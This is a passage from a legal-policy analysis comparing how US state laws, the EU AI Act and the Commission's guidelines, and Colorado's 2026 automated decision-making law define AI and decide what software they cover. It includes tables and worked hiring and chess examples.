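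### The state texts

The state legislatures mostly started from the OECD's 2023 definition and changed a few words. Section 3110, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2025), is part of a law on disclosing the data used to train generative AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* added its definition to the employment part of the state's Human Rights Act. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* applies to AI more generally and took effect on 1 January 2026.

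Texas's definition matches the one in Colorado's 2024 act word for word. Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, sets Colorado's definition beside the OECD and EU versions in the presentation *Defining “AI”*. Colorado repealed the 2024 act before it took effect and replaced it with a law that focuses on decisions about people.

| Text | Kind of system | Objectives | Outputs | Autonomy |
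|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 3110 | "engineered or machine-based" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | No examples | The system "varies in its level of autonomy" |
| Colorado, 2024 (repealed), and Texas | "any machine-based system" | "any explicit or implicit objective" | "including" the OECD's four examples | Not mentioned |
| Illinois | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "such as" the OECD's four examples | Not mentioned |
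| New York, 2026 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| Federal, 2020 | "machine-based system" | "human-defined objectives" | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Not mentioned |

Every state text in the table uses some form of "infer", so the dispute over rule-based programs applies to each of them. The state lists of outputs differ, but this has little practical effect because none of them is exhaustive.

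The words "engineered or" in California's definition come from a definition by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended adding them by citing research on organoid intelligence. Researchers in that field try to compute with biological matter instead of silicon, so the added words make no practical difference to an employer buying recruitment software.

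The wording on autonomy could cause more trouble. By the time California adopted its definition, the OECD had dropped its old phrase about operating with "varying levels" of autonomy because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time. California's definition lends itself to that reading because it refers to "a" system that "varies in its level of autonomy". If a tool always recommends one of three options and waits for a person to choose, its owner could argue that it is not AI because its autonomy never varies. The argument should fail because the committee wanted the definition to cover AI at different levels of complexity.

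California also wrote that a system "can" infer, where the OECD wrote that it "infers". If a buyer switches off a product's trained model, the product might still meet California's definition even though it no longer infers anything.

The state had good reason to want a single definition of AI. The committee counted 63 bills and resolutions containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the 2023–24 session, up from 13 in the previous one. Its analysis lists the definitions in twelve related bills. Eight used the phrase "human-defined objectives", two used the OECD's newer wording, and two defined AI as imitating or simulating human intelligence. Another 25 bills used the term without defining it.

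The same sentence now appears in several California laws, with quite different consequences. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* uses it in a rule that bars defendants who developed or used AI from claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Justia's *CA Govt Code § 11546.45.5* (2024) places it next to a separate definition of an "automated decision system", which lists the same four techniques as New York City's statute. A program that does not qualify as AI can therefore still be an automated decision system if it uses one of the other techniques.

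New York changed its definition within months. Its first law on frontier models, the most powerful AI models, copied the 2020 federal definition, including the three steps. Counsel Stack's text of the law, *§ 1420. Definitions*, also separately defined a "model weight" as a numerical parameter that developers adjust through training. The legislature then replaced the whole article. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and that it brings some key definitions into line with California's. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

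The current wording, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), applies California's sentence to an "artificial intelligence model" rather than to AI in general. This is a large change in wording, but it probably brings few new developers under the law. The original text applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations at a cost of over $100 million, and nobody spends that much training a hand-written program.

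### Where learning comes back in

Texas came close to defining AI by how developers make it. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, as Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced it, covered "machine learning and related technologies that use data to train statistical models" if they enabled computers to do tasks normally associated with human intelligence or perception. That wording would have excluded the personnel manager's program. A later version still referred to machine learning, but the legislature switched to the OECD-style sentence before passing the bill.

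The Texas legislature had a definition limited to machine learning in front of it and chose a broader one, so a court would have some reason to read "infers" as covering other kinds of software. The act also requires courts to construe it broadly.

The Texas Legislature also allowed the attorney general to ask what data someone used "to program or train" a system. That wording is limited evidence that a system can be AI without any training, because the same phrase was in Capriglione's original bill, where the definition required machine learning.

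By contrast, Virginia's House Bill 2094, on discrimination by high-risk AI, reportedly replaced the OECD's "machine-based system" with "machine learning-based system". That change alone would greatly reduce the definition's scope, excluding medical expert systems and the personnel manager's program, however well they inferred, but still covering the fitted hiring model. MultiState's *AI Policy Defined* notes that Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill, so employers never had to work with this definition.

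State definitions of generative AI can also reintroduce a learning requirement. California's section 3110 requires the system's output to emulate "the structure and characteristics" of its training data, so ELIZA, which had no training data, could not qualify. The Illinois definition instead covers an "automated computing system" that responds to human prompts or queries with outputs that "simulate human-produced content", as ELIZA's scripted replies did in the 1960s.

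Illinois also provides that AI "includes" generative AI, so a scripted chatbot might count as AI there even if it infers nothing. Utah's definition reportedly excludes such chatbots by requiring that a system be trained on data and produce "non-scripted" outputs.

Even California's text may cover changes that don't alter a model's weights. FindLaw's copy of section 3110 defines a "substantial modification" as an update that materially changes what a generative system does or how well it performs, "including the results of retraining or fine tuning". The word "including" leaves room for updates that involve neither. A company that rewrites the standing instructions in its chatbot's prompt changes no weights, but could make a substantial modification if the chatbot then does something materially different.

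### How common the OECD wording is

The MultiState briefing, from a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that nearly all state AI bills now start from the OECD definition. The trend is real, but the sentence the briefing presents as the shared standard is NIST's, which refers to a system that "can" generate outputs and does not contain "infer". The briefing also says Colorado's 2024 act used that sentence nearly verbatim, but the act contained "infers" and "explicit or implicit". A count of states using "the OECD definition" can therefore include laws that differ on whether they include "infer", the word that matters most.

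Bills are also a poor guide to law because most fail. Walker claims more modestly that several states had enacted an OECD-style definition by November 2025. Some legislators still write their own definitions. A Georgia bill, for example, defined AI as a system that emulates a person's ability to take in information and use it to imitate a human thought process.

Mitchell knows of no practitioners who use the OECD definition, but Walker points out that BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, recommends it to lawmakers. They can both be right, because engineers don't need a legal definition to build a model, while a company that sells software in fifty states benefits from having fewer definitions to check.

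Legislatures can accept such a broad definition because, as Kaminski told Colorado's AI task force, other parts of the law often limit what is covered. Colorado's 2024 act exempted calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers from its high-risk category unless they made consequential decisions. Its drafters evidently doubted that the word "infers" in the definition would exclude such tools.

Under the Texas Legislature's act, a person may not develop or deploy AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. An employer whose scoring program unintentionally rejects more women than men therefore gains little from proving that the program isn't AI.

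The definition matters more in practice to a Texas government agency with a scripted chatbot on its website. The act requires agencies to tell people they are interacting with an AI system, even when that would be obvious to a reasonable person. It is uncertain whether a chatbot that only follows a script "infers" its replies, but an agency can avoid the question by posting the notice anyway.

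## The EU AI Act's definition and the Commission's guidelines

The European Union gives companies more official help than Texas or California does in working out whether their software "infers". Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act adapts the OECD's 2023 definition, and Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, explains it. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals have no binding force of their own. The European Commission finalised its guidelines on the definition on 29 July 2025. They aren't binding either, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the definition authoritatively.

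The EU AI Act's prohibitions and its rules on high-risk systems apply only to AI systems, so a company can be fined under them only if its system meets the Act's definition. According to Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, the maximum fine is 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice and 3% for breaking the high-risk rules. These fines can be larger than New York City's, which are at most $1,500 per violation.

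### The list that legislators dropped

The Commission's first draft, in 2021, defined AI by technique. An AI system was software "developed with one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" that could generate outputs for human-defined objectives. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a working paper with comments from Hungary, Ireland and France, reproduces the wording.

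The annex listed three groups of techniques. The first two were machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", according to Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The third covered statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. Under this draft, the hiring model fitted to the records of Ana, Ben and Cal counted as AI both as machine learning and as a statistical approach.

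The final Act has no such list. It drops the statistical group and moves machine learning and the logic- and knowledge-based approaches to recital 12, as examples of techniques that "enable inference".

A regulator could argue that fitting a formula to past cases is supervised learning, whatever statisticians call it. A bank's lawyer could argue that legislators meant to exclude ordinary statistics, but the regulator's argument is stronger because recital 12 covers approaches that "learn from data how to achieve certain objectives", and a fitted regression does that.

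### Seven elements

The European Commission divides Article 3(1) into seven elements and reads most of them so broadly that they exclude very little.

| Element | The Commission's reading | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Any hardware and software, including quantum and biological computers | No ordinary software |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from people | Systems that people control by hand throughout |
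| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Optional | Nothing |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that a developer coded, or that someone can deduce from the system's behaviour | Almost nothing |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | An "indispensable condition" | Most traditional software |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad categories of output | Little that would interest a regulator |
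| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Includes effects on data flows and other software | Almost nothing |

A system can have autonomy even if a person types in every input. It only has to produce an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. The personnel manager's program would meet this requirement. The Commission adds that autonomy does not depend on a particular technique, such as machine learning.

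The outputs don't separate AI from other software either. The Commission acknowledges that software has made predictions for decades and that both AI and non-AI systems can make recommendations. One of its examples is a recruitment system that suggests whom to hire. If the employer applies the suggestion automatically, the output becomes a decision, but the system meets the output element of the definition either way. In New York City, the same change in the employer's practice could determine whether the law applies.

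The remaining element of the definition is inference. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) cites a commentary on the final text, according to which inference is the only characteristic that separates AI systems from classical software. The Commission says nearly the same.

In a 2024 consultation, the Commission asked people who had to apply the definition to rate from 1 to 10 how badly each element needed clarification. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, reports in *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) that 142 respondents gave "infers" a 10, while 125 gave "machine-based system" a 1. In its response, *AI Act consultation definition of AI system and prohibited practices*, the bank lobby group AFME asked how "basic data processing" differs from "a model that infers". The Commission's answer to that question is the weakest part of the guidelines.

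Many respondents also wanted the Commission to exclude logistic regression and decision trees, arguing that these models don't learn after deployment. The Act's wording doesn't support that argument, because it says only that a system "may" adapt. Others feared that developers would relabel AI as traditional software to avoid the law. CEPS warns that industry bodies, providers and deployers made up 47% of respondents and ordinary citizens under 6%, so the number of requests for an exclusion is poor evidence that it would be a good idea.

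### Human rules and human knowledge

Recital 12 says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It also counts approaches that infer "from encoded knowledge or symbolic representation of the task" as AI techniques. But people encode that knowledge, usually as rules. Data Protection Report calls this a contradiction and argues that the guidelines made it worse.

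The passages can be reconciled by distinguishing a payroll program from an expert system. A payroll program carries out instructions that a person wrote, such as "pay time and a half after forty hours". An expert system keeps its knowledge separate from a general procedure, called an inference engine, that draws conclusions from it. Suppose a doctor supplies one rule that fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis, and another that a patient with suspected meningitis and a penicillin allergy needs a different antibiotic. Given a patient with a fever, a stiff neck and a penicillin allergy, the engine applies the rules one after the other and recommends a different antibiotic, although nobody wrote a rule leading directly from those three facts to that advice.

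*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) supports this approach. It treats inferring *how* to reach a conclusion as the crucial capability, and notes that the recital's mention of encoded knowledge fits that reading. On this view, the personnel manager's program is outside the Act because a person fixed the whole calculation, whereas the OECD definition gives a less definite answer.

The distinction is slight for small systems. A programmer could rewrite the doctor's two rules as a few nested "if" statements that give identical advice to every patient, but only the original version would have an inference engine.

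The Commission is also inconsistent about which systems count as AI. It lists "sorting, searching, matching, chaining" among the operations by which a knowledge-based system can reason, but excludes database software that sorts and filters. It calls early medical expert systems a "prominent example" of AI, but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell the two apart.

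### Inference in the building phase

The guidelines are more useful on the words "how to", which caused difficulty under the OECD text. Engineers usually use "inference" to mean running a model, which the Commission considers too narrow. The Commission divides a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase. Recital 12 supports this reading because its description of inference includes a capability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data".

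The fitted hiring model therefore counts as an AI system mainly because gradient descent set its weights. It remains one even if nobody changes those weights again, because the Commission does not require every element of the definition to be present in both phases.

This also explains why adaptiveness, or self-learning while in use, can be optional. A model that does all its learning before release is not adaptive, but it has already inferred how to generate its outputs.

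On this reading, the EU test is similar to New York City's, since under both, whether software counts as AI depends on how it was developed. The EU test is wider because it includes knowledge-based systems and does not require a computer to have set the weights "in order to improve the accuracy" of a prediction.

The Commission's reading doesn't fully fit Article 3(1), in which a system infers from "the input it receives". For a finished hiring tool, the natural meaning of "input" is an applicant's CV, not the records its developer used years earlier. The Commission keeps some flexibility by saying that the capability to derive models refers "primarily", but not only, to the building phase. Its reading is still better than the alternative. If running any formula counted as inferring how to generate an output, the personnel manager's program would qualify and the recital's exclusion of human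 rules would exclude little.

### Four exclusions

The Commission then lists systems that may fall outside the definition even though some of them "infer in a narrow manner".

| Group | Examples | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up a weather simulation or allocates satellite bandwidth | The system does not go beyond "basic data processing" |
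| Basic data processing | Database searches, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards | The system follows fixed human instructions |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that uses minimax search | The system applies predefined rules instead of learning from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting a share price from its historical average | A basic statistical rule can match the system's performance |

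Few people would object to excluding basic data processing, since a dashboard that charts last month's sales doesn't learn or recommend anything. The Commission's reasons for the other exclusions are much harder to defend.

#### Optimisation and paragraph 42

Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or that "accelerate and approximate" established methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission says these models "have the capacity to infer" but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". But according to recital 12, an AI system's capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling".

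The Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised this within days of the first version of the guidelines. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) points out that, under the recital, any one of learning, reasoning or modelling is enough to go beyond basic data processing. A model that learned from data therefore meets that test.

The Commission's defenders could remove the formal contradiction by reading the recital as describing only inference by *AI systems*, which leaves room for a lesser kind of inference by other software. But if ordinary software can also infer, inference can't distinguish AI from other software, which is what the Commission uses it for. The guidelines offer another criterion, a "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output", but adjusting output autonomously sounds like adaptiveness, which the Commission has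 just called optional.

Paragraph 42 also conflicts with paragraph 46, where the Commission describes basic data processing as involving no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of a system's life. Fitting a regression to data is learning during the building phase, so a fitted regression can't be basic data processing under the Commission's description.

The Commission suggests that long use "could be" a sign that a system is basic. ICCL called this reasoning "bizarre", and it conflicts with the Commission's other examples. Medical expert systems date from the 1970s, and e-mail providers have used trained spam filters for more than twenty years, yet the guidelines treat both as AI. Data Protection Report suggests the reason may be that the Act is aimed at new technologies whose risks people don't yet understand. But the Act already exempts many older high-risk systems until their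 design changes significantly, so the definition didn't need to take age into account.

Paragraph 42 makes more sense as an exclusion for learned models that only make another calculation faster. In the weather example, a trained model approximates the behaviour of clouds, and scientists' equations do the rest. Paragraph 45 contrasts adjustments that improve "computational performance" with adjustments to "decision making models". ICCL relies on this contrast to argue that logistic regression is covered when an authority uses it to decide who gets public benefits. On the same reasoning, the hiring model is covered, because its output is the judgement about the applicant. (Banks care about the answer because many of them use logistic regression to score borrowers.)

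This is the best reading of the paragraph, though the satellite example doesn't fit it well. In that example, a model predicts network traffic and helps allocate power and bandwidth. Those outputs look like predictions and decisions in the ordinary sense, and nothing in Article 3(1) makes the definition depend on whether a model serves another calculation.

#### Prediction and paragraph 49

Paragraph 49 excludes all systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. The Commission's examples are a historical average price, last week's average temperature and a support team's mean time to resolve a request. Analysts use such figures as a baseline to judge whether a more advanced model is worth using.

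The general rule is harder to apply than the examples. Ana, Ben and Cal had an average rating of 5.7. A program that predicted 5.7 for every applicant would have an average squared error of 2.9 on those three records, compared with 0.11 for the fitted model, which clearly beats that baseline. But if linear regression is a "basic statistical learning rule", a basic rule can by definition achieve the model's performance. The Commission doesn't say how basic a rule must be.

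A vendor might also train a large neural network on bad records and get predictions no more accurate than using the average for every applicant. A literal reading of paragraph 49 would exclude that network because it performs poorly, even though it still ranks applicants, which the average can't do. Schuett warned against definitions that exclude faulty systems, and New York City's rule avoids this problem.

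A sensible regulator would apply paragraph 49 only to programs like those in its examples, which do little more than calculate an average. That requires ignoring the word "all" at the start of the paragraph, but the Commission's conclusion that "no automatic determination" is possible for any kind of system supports the narrower reading.

#### Chess and classical heuristics

A minimax program chooses a chess move by looking ahead. Suppose that after move A the opponent has two replies, which lead to positions scored +3 and −5 for the program. After move B, the replies lead to +1 and 0. The program scores each move by the opponent's best reply, so A gets −5 and B gets 0, and it plays B. A person wrote the formula that scores each position, which might count a rook as five pawns.

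The Commission excludes this program because it applies predefined rules and needs no "prior learning from data". The doctor's expert system doesn't need it either. Both combine human knowledge with a general procedure and reach conclusions that nobody wrote down in advance. The guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that can make a system AI, and minimax, which this program uses, is a search method.

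Companies will draw analogies from the chess program to their own software. A firm whose hand-written software searches for the best way to allocate shifts or hospital beds can cite the chess program to argue that its software is outside the Act, and a regulator can cite the expert system to argue the opposite.

### The case for judging each system separately

The Commission says that nobody should apply the definition "mechanically", and that the result should depend on each system's architecture and functionality. A good argument for this is that a strict test of whether a model came from data would classify even a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average as AI. The average is the single number that minimises the squared error on past data, so the program is a regression with one learned number. Excluding it would mean drawing a line by degree somewhere between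 the average and the neural network, and there is no mathematical rule for where to draw it.

Developers could also design around a precise threshold. CEPS recommended that only models with significant complexity and learning capabilities count as AI. A vendor could keep its product just below that threshold, much as vendors could have sidestepped New York City's draft rule. An authority that looks at the whole system can disregard such manoeuvres. It can also deal with systems that combine techniques. According to Data Protection Report, for example, an image classifier that uses both logistic regression and reinforcement learning is unlikely to benefit from the optimisation exclusion.

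Mistakes in the guidelines are easier to correct than mistakes in the Act. The Commission has said the guidelines will "evolve over time", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on 'AI' definition under act* (2025). Most AI systems face no duties under the Act, so misjudging whether a system meets the definition often has no consequences.

These points justify flexibility but not bad reasons. Judging each system separately still requires criteria, and a company has to make the first judgement itself. The law firm Reed Smith complains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* that the guidelines lack the practical "grip" that would let a company assess its position with certainty. Linklaters, another law firm, thinks they give some assurance about traditional software. That is fair for spreadsheets and database searches, but much less so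 for anything fitted to data.

The European Commission (2025) issued the first version of its guidelines in February, and ICCL published its criticism the same month. The Commission could have improved the reasoning in the July text, but that text still contains the sentences ICCL quoted on basic data processing, years of use and performance.

Data Protection Report advises companies to ask first whether their tool does something that the Act prohibits or treats as high-risk, and to look at the exclusions from the definition only if the use is high-risk. This is sound advice, because an authority or court can disregard paragraphs 42 and 49, and a firm that scores people with a fitted model would be unwise to rest its whole compliance plan on either.

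### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without changing the definition of an AI system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, changes Article 3 only by rewriting the definition of "safety component" and adding definitions for two sizes of company.

Another change, the new Annex XIV, suggests what legislators consider to be AI. It sorts AI systems into categories for the bodies that will check some high-risk products. One category covers "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" and systems "based on search and optimisation"; another mentions agentic AI. The annex only sorts systems that already count as AI, so it doesn't make every search program an AI system. But it makes it hard to argue, as the chess example might suggest, that a system falls outside the Act merely because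 it works by search.

The amended Article 10 also has a rule for high-risk AI systems that do not use "techniques involving the training of AI models". This rule would be pointless if every AI system had to learn from data. The EU definition therefore can't depend only on whether a system has learned weights, although the Commission's emphasis on the building phase makes it resemble such a test.

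According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The main rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027. The cutoff date for exempting older systems moved with them, so the 2 August 2026 date in a footnote to the Commission's guidelines is outdated.

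### Questions before the Court of Justice

Judges in Bulgaria have sent the Court of Justice questions about the Act, but none of the questions is directly about the meaning of Article 3(1). *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identifies two references as the first EU cases to invoke the Act's substantive provisions.

In one case, a telecoms company sued a customer over an unpaid phone bill, and the customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees gave rise to a right to an explanation under Article 86 (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making*, 2025). The Sofia District Court referred 17 questions about Article 86 and consumer law, which are published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025).

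The definition would have been a good place to start. One disputed charge is the difference between two monthly fees, multiplied by the months left on the contract. If a programmer wrote that formula into the billing software, recital 12 seems to exclude the software, and Article 86, which covers only high-risk AI systems, could not then apply. The same court made a second reference in the dispute in July 2025. *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, records that the Court of Justice rejected the reference that December as manifestly inadmissible because it lacked sufficient information.

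The other case, between two insurers, is more relevant, and EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists it as pending. An expert witness used software to prepare a report, and MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes a program that simulates a road accident from data an expert enters. The Bulgarian court asks whether "high-risk AI system" includes software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence".

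That wording groups automation with AI, although Article 3(1) is meant to separate them. If the program only applies equations of motion that people wrote, there is a strong argument that it is ordinary software. EU Law Radar notes, however, that the relevant high-risk category covers systems intended for use by a judicial authority or on its behalf, and that an expert witness is not a judicial authority. The Court could answer no on that ground alone, without deciding what "infers" means.

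## Colorado and California: defining the technology by the decision

Colorado's new law covers automated outcomes like those in the Bulgarian court's question, whether or not AI produces them. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the state's 2024 AI act before that act took effect. The new act regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) instead of the "high-risk" AI systems covered by the old one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new act applies to decisions companies make from 1 January 2027.

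The duties changed too. The 2024 act required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes the new act as mainly about notice. A company must tell people in advance that it uses ADMT. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain what part the technology played. That person can then correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", have a human reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem.

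### A definition without AI

The Colorado General Assembly defined automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output". The output can be a prediction, recommendation, classification, ranking, score or "other information". The technology meets the definition only if someone uses the output "to make, guide, or assist a decision, judgment, or determination concerning an individual".

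The definition of ADMT doesn't depend on who set the weights or whether the system infers anything. The fitted hiring model and the personnel manager's program both turn data about Ana, Ben and Cal into scores, so both are ADMT if an employer uses the scores to choose among the three. A pocket calculator might also qualify if the legislature had not excluded calculators by name.

There are three exclusions:

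- **Named technologies.** These are anti-malware, anti-virus software, calculators, databases, data storage, firewalls, domain registration, website loading, networking, spam and robocall filters, spell-checkers, web caching, web hosting and some spreadsheets.
- **Clerical tools.** The act excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review.
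- **Some natural-language tools.** This exclusion has two conditions, which concern the tool's purpose and its terms of use.

Under the spreadsheet exclusion, a spreadsheet is exempt only if it requires human analysis and does not "use machine learning, foundation models, or large language models". If the personnel manager keeps the one-point and two-point weights in a spreadsheet, that involves no machine learning. If somebody types in 0.89 and 1.89 instead, the spreadsheet still only multiplies and adds, but a computer found those numbers by fitting a model to data. The act leaves unclear whether that counts as using machine learning. Either spreadsheet might also lose the exemption if it ranks applicants by itself, because it may no longer require human analysis.

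The exclusions for databases and calculators have no such conditions. A vendor could argue that its screening software is a database, but the argument is weak if the software also ranks the people whose records it stores.

The natural-language exclusion covers technology that "communicates with consumers in natural language", or by other means that an average consumer readily understands. Its purpose must be "providing consumers with information, making referrals or recommendations, answering questions, or generating other content". The two conditions are that the technology is:

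- "not contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision; and
- "subject to an acceptable use policy that prohibits generated content" from being used in one.

Neither condition depends on how the software works. If someone configures a chatbot for hiring, it can lose the exclusion without any change to its weights. The term "a person" is broad enough to include the customer as well as the developer.

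### How much influence counts

Duties apply only when a company uses ADMT to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Consequential decisions concern access, eligibility, selection or pay in seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. "Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" don't count.

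"De minimis" means too small to matter, but the act does not define how small that is. In August the attorney general's office proposed two possible definitions in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An output is de minimis if it | has "only a trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" | is "not a substantial factor" |
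| If other factors mattered more | That alone does not make the output de minimis | The output may be de minimis if they played "a significantly larger role" |
| Evidence that helps the company | The decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output, never saw it, or decided against it | The decision-maker had the expertise and authority to review substantial other information, did so, and reached a result consistent with it |

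Under both versions, the department would start by presuming material influence if a score, ranking or similar output was about the person concerned, was consistent with the outcome, and was either reviewed by the decision-maker or used to screen what the decision-maker saw. The law firm Fisher Phillips thought this described most CV-ranking software, and gave the example of a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list. Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, expected companies to find it easier to avoid the act under Standard 2.

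In a hypothetical example from Data & Society, a score counts for 49% of a decision and an interview counts for 51%. New York City's rule would not cover the score, but Standard 1 would, because 49% is hardly trifling. Standard 2 probably would too, because 51% is not significantly larger than 49%.

Suppose instead that the score counts for 20% and eight other factors count for 10% each. Standard 1 still covers the tool, but it is unclear whether Standard 2 does. The score has twice the weight of any other factor but only a quarter of their combined weight. The department wrote "other relevant factors" in the plural, which favours combining them. On that reading, the most important single factor in a decision could be de minimis, which is a strange use of the term.

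Standard 2 also fits poorly with the act's history. An article on the legal site Mondaq describes the state working group proposal that introduced "materially influence". That phrase was a stricter test than the 2024 act's "substantial factor", which only required AI to assist a decision and be capable of altering it. The department defined de minimis as "not a substantial factor", which brought back the old phrase, apparently with a more demanding meaning. The attorney general has power to clarify how "materially influence" applies, but a consumer group could argue that Standard 2 changes what the phrase means.

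### Objections from both sides

The department chose Standard 2 in its October draft. The US Chamber of Commerce supported that choice but wanted further changes. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on the Chamber's behalf to presuming that an output influenced a decision because it is "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw argued that this presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate tools because a competent reviewer will often agree with them. The Chamber's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* had made the same point against Standard 1.

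The logic of the presumption is sound, although it can cover decisions the software did not influence. If a recruiter sees the scores but ignores them, reads 100 applications carefully, and reaches the same result as the software in 90 cases, the presumption would apply to all 90. But it only decides who has to produce evidence, and the employer is in a much better position than a rejected applicant to show what the recruiter read.

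Crenshaw's other main request, which would change the act more, was for the department to confirm that "if-then" rules and eligibility thresholds set by people are not covered ADMT, because such tools "exercise no discretion of their own". Granting it would bring back a test based on how the software was built. The personnel manager's program also applies criteria that a person set in advance, so its owner would have a good argument for exemption.

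The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) describes an organisation that gives home buyers grants for closing costs. The organisation's software finds that an applicant earns more than the $75,000 limit, an employee reviews the result, and the organisation refuses the grant. The department treated the software as covered automated decision-making technology (ADMT), although comparing an income with a limit takes one line of code.

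The department also accepted consistent use of a fixed cut-off, such as the minimum grade-point average in Standard 1, as evidence *against* material influence. The two positions are compatible if a person applies the cut-off separately from the software, but they are hard to reconcile when the software applies it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted stronger rules. It submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, and its counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing on 26 October. Standard 2 does have weaknesses for consumers. Two of its four grounds for rebuttal, authority and expertise, describe the reviewer's job and not what the reviewer did with a particular application. Standard 2 also omits one of Standard 1's best ideas, giving employers credit when the decision-maker records a judgement before seeing the score. Such a record is much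 better evidence of independence than a later statement that the score made no difference.

### The adopted rules and the xAI lawsuit

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026) quotes from the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, and the trigger that Crenshaw opposed appears to be gone. The presumption now applies if the software produces something like a rank or score about a person and the company reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". To rebut the presumption, the company can now cite, among other evidence, a decision that contradicts the output.

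If so, the Chamber may regret part of its request, because removing the trigger but keeping the presumption would apply it to more cases. In the example of the careful recruiter, the presumption would cover all 100 applications instead of 90, and the employer would have to use the ten disagreements as evidence.

The rules also include a hiring example in which a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has no such evidence. Employers must also show that the reviewer "had the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review, which could be difficult for those who bought the software to save time. Staney doubts that many recruitment teams could prove any of this today.

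As of 3 December the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. The act requires the attorney general to have rules on disclosures and consumer rights in place by 1 January. Crenshaw had asked for at least twelve months between publication and compliance, but the October draft kept the January date. The department offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

Companies could have duties from 1 January that Colorado's attorney general cannot yet enforce. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 act, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement. Polis signed the replacement 17 days later, but the case continued. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October. According to Staney, the hold also covers the new act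 and lasts until two weeks after the judge rules, and the judge had not ruled by early December. State discrimination law still applies to companies' decisions.

### California's two thresholds

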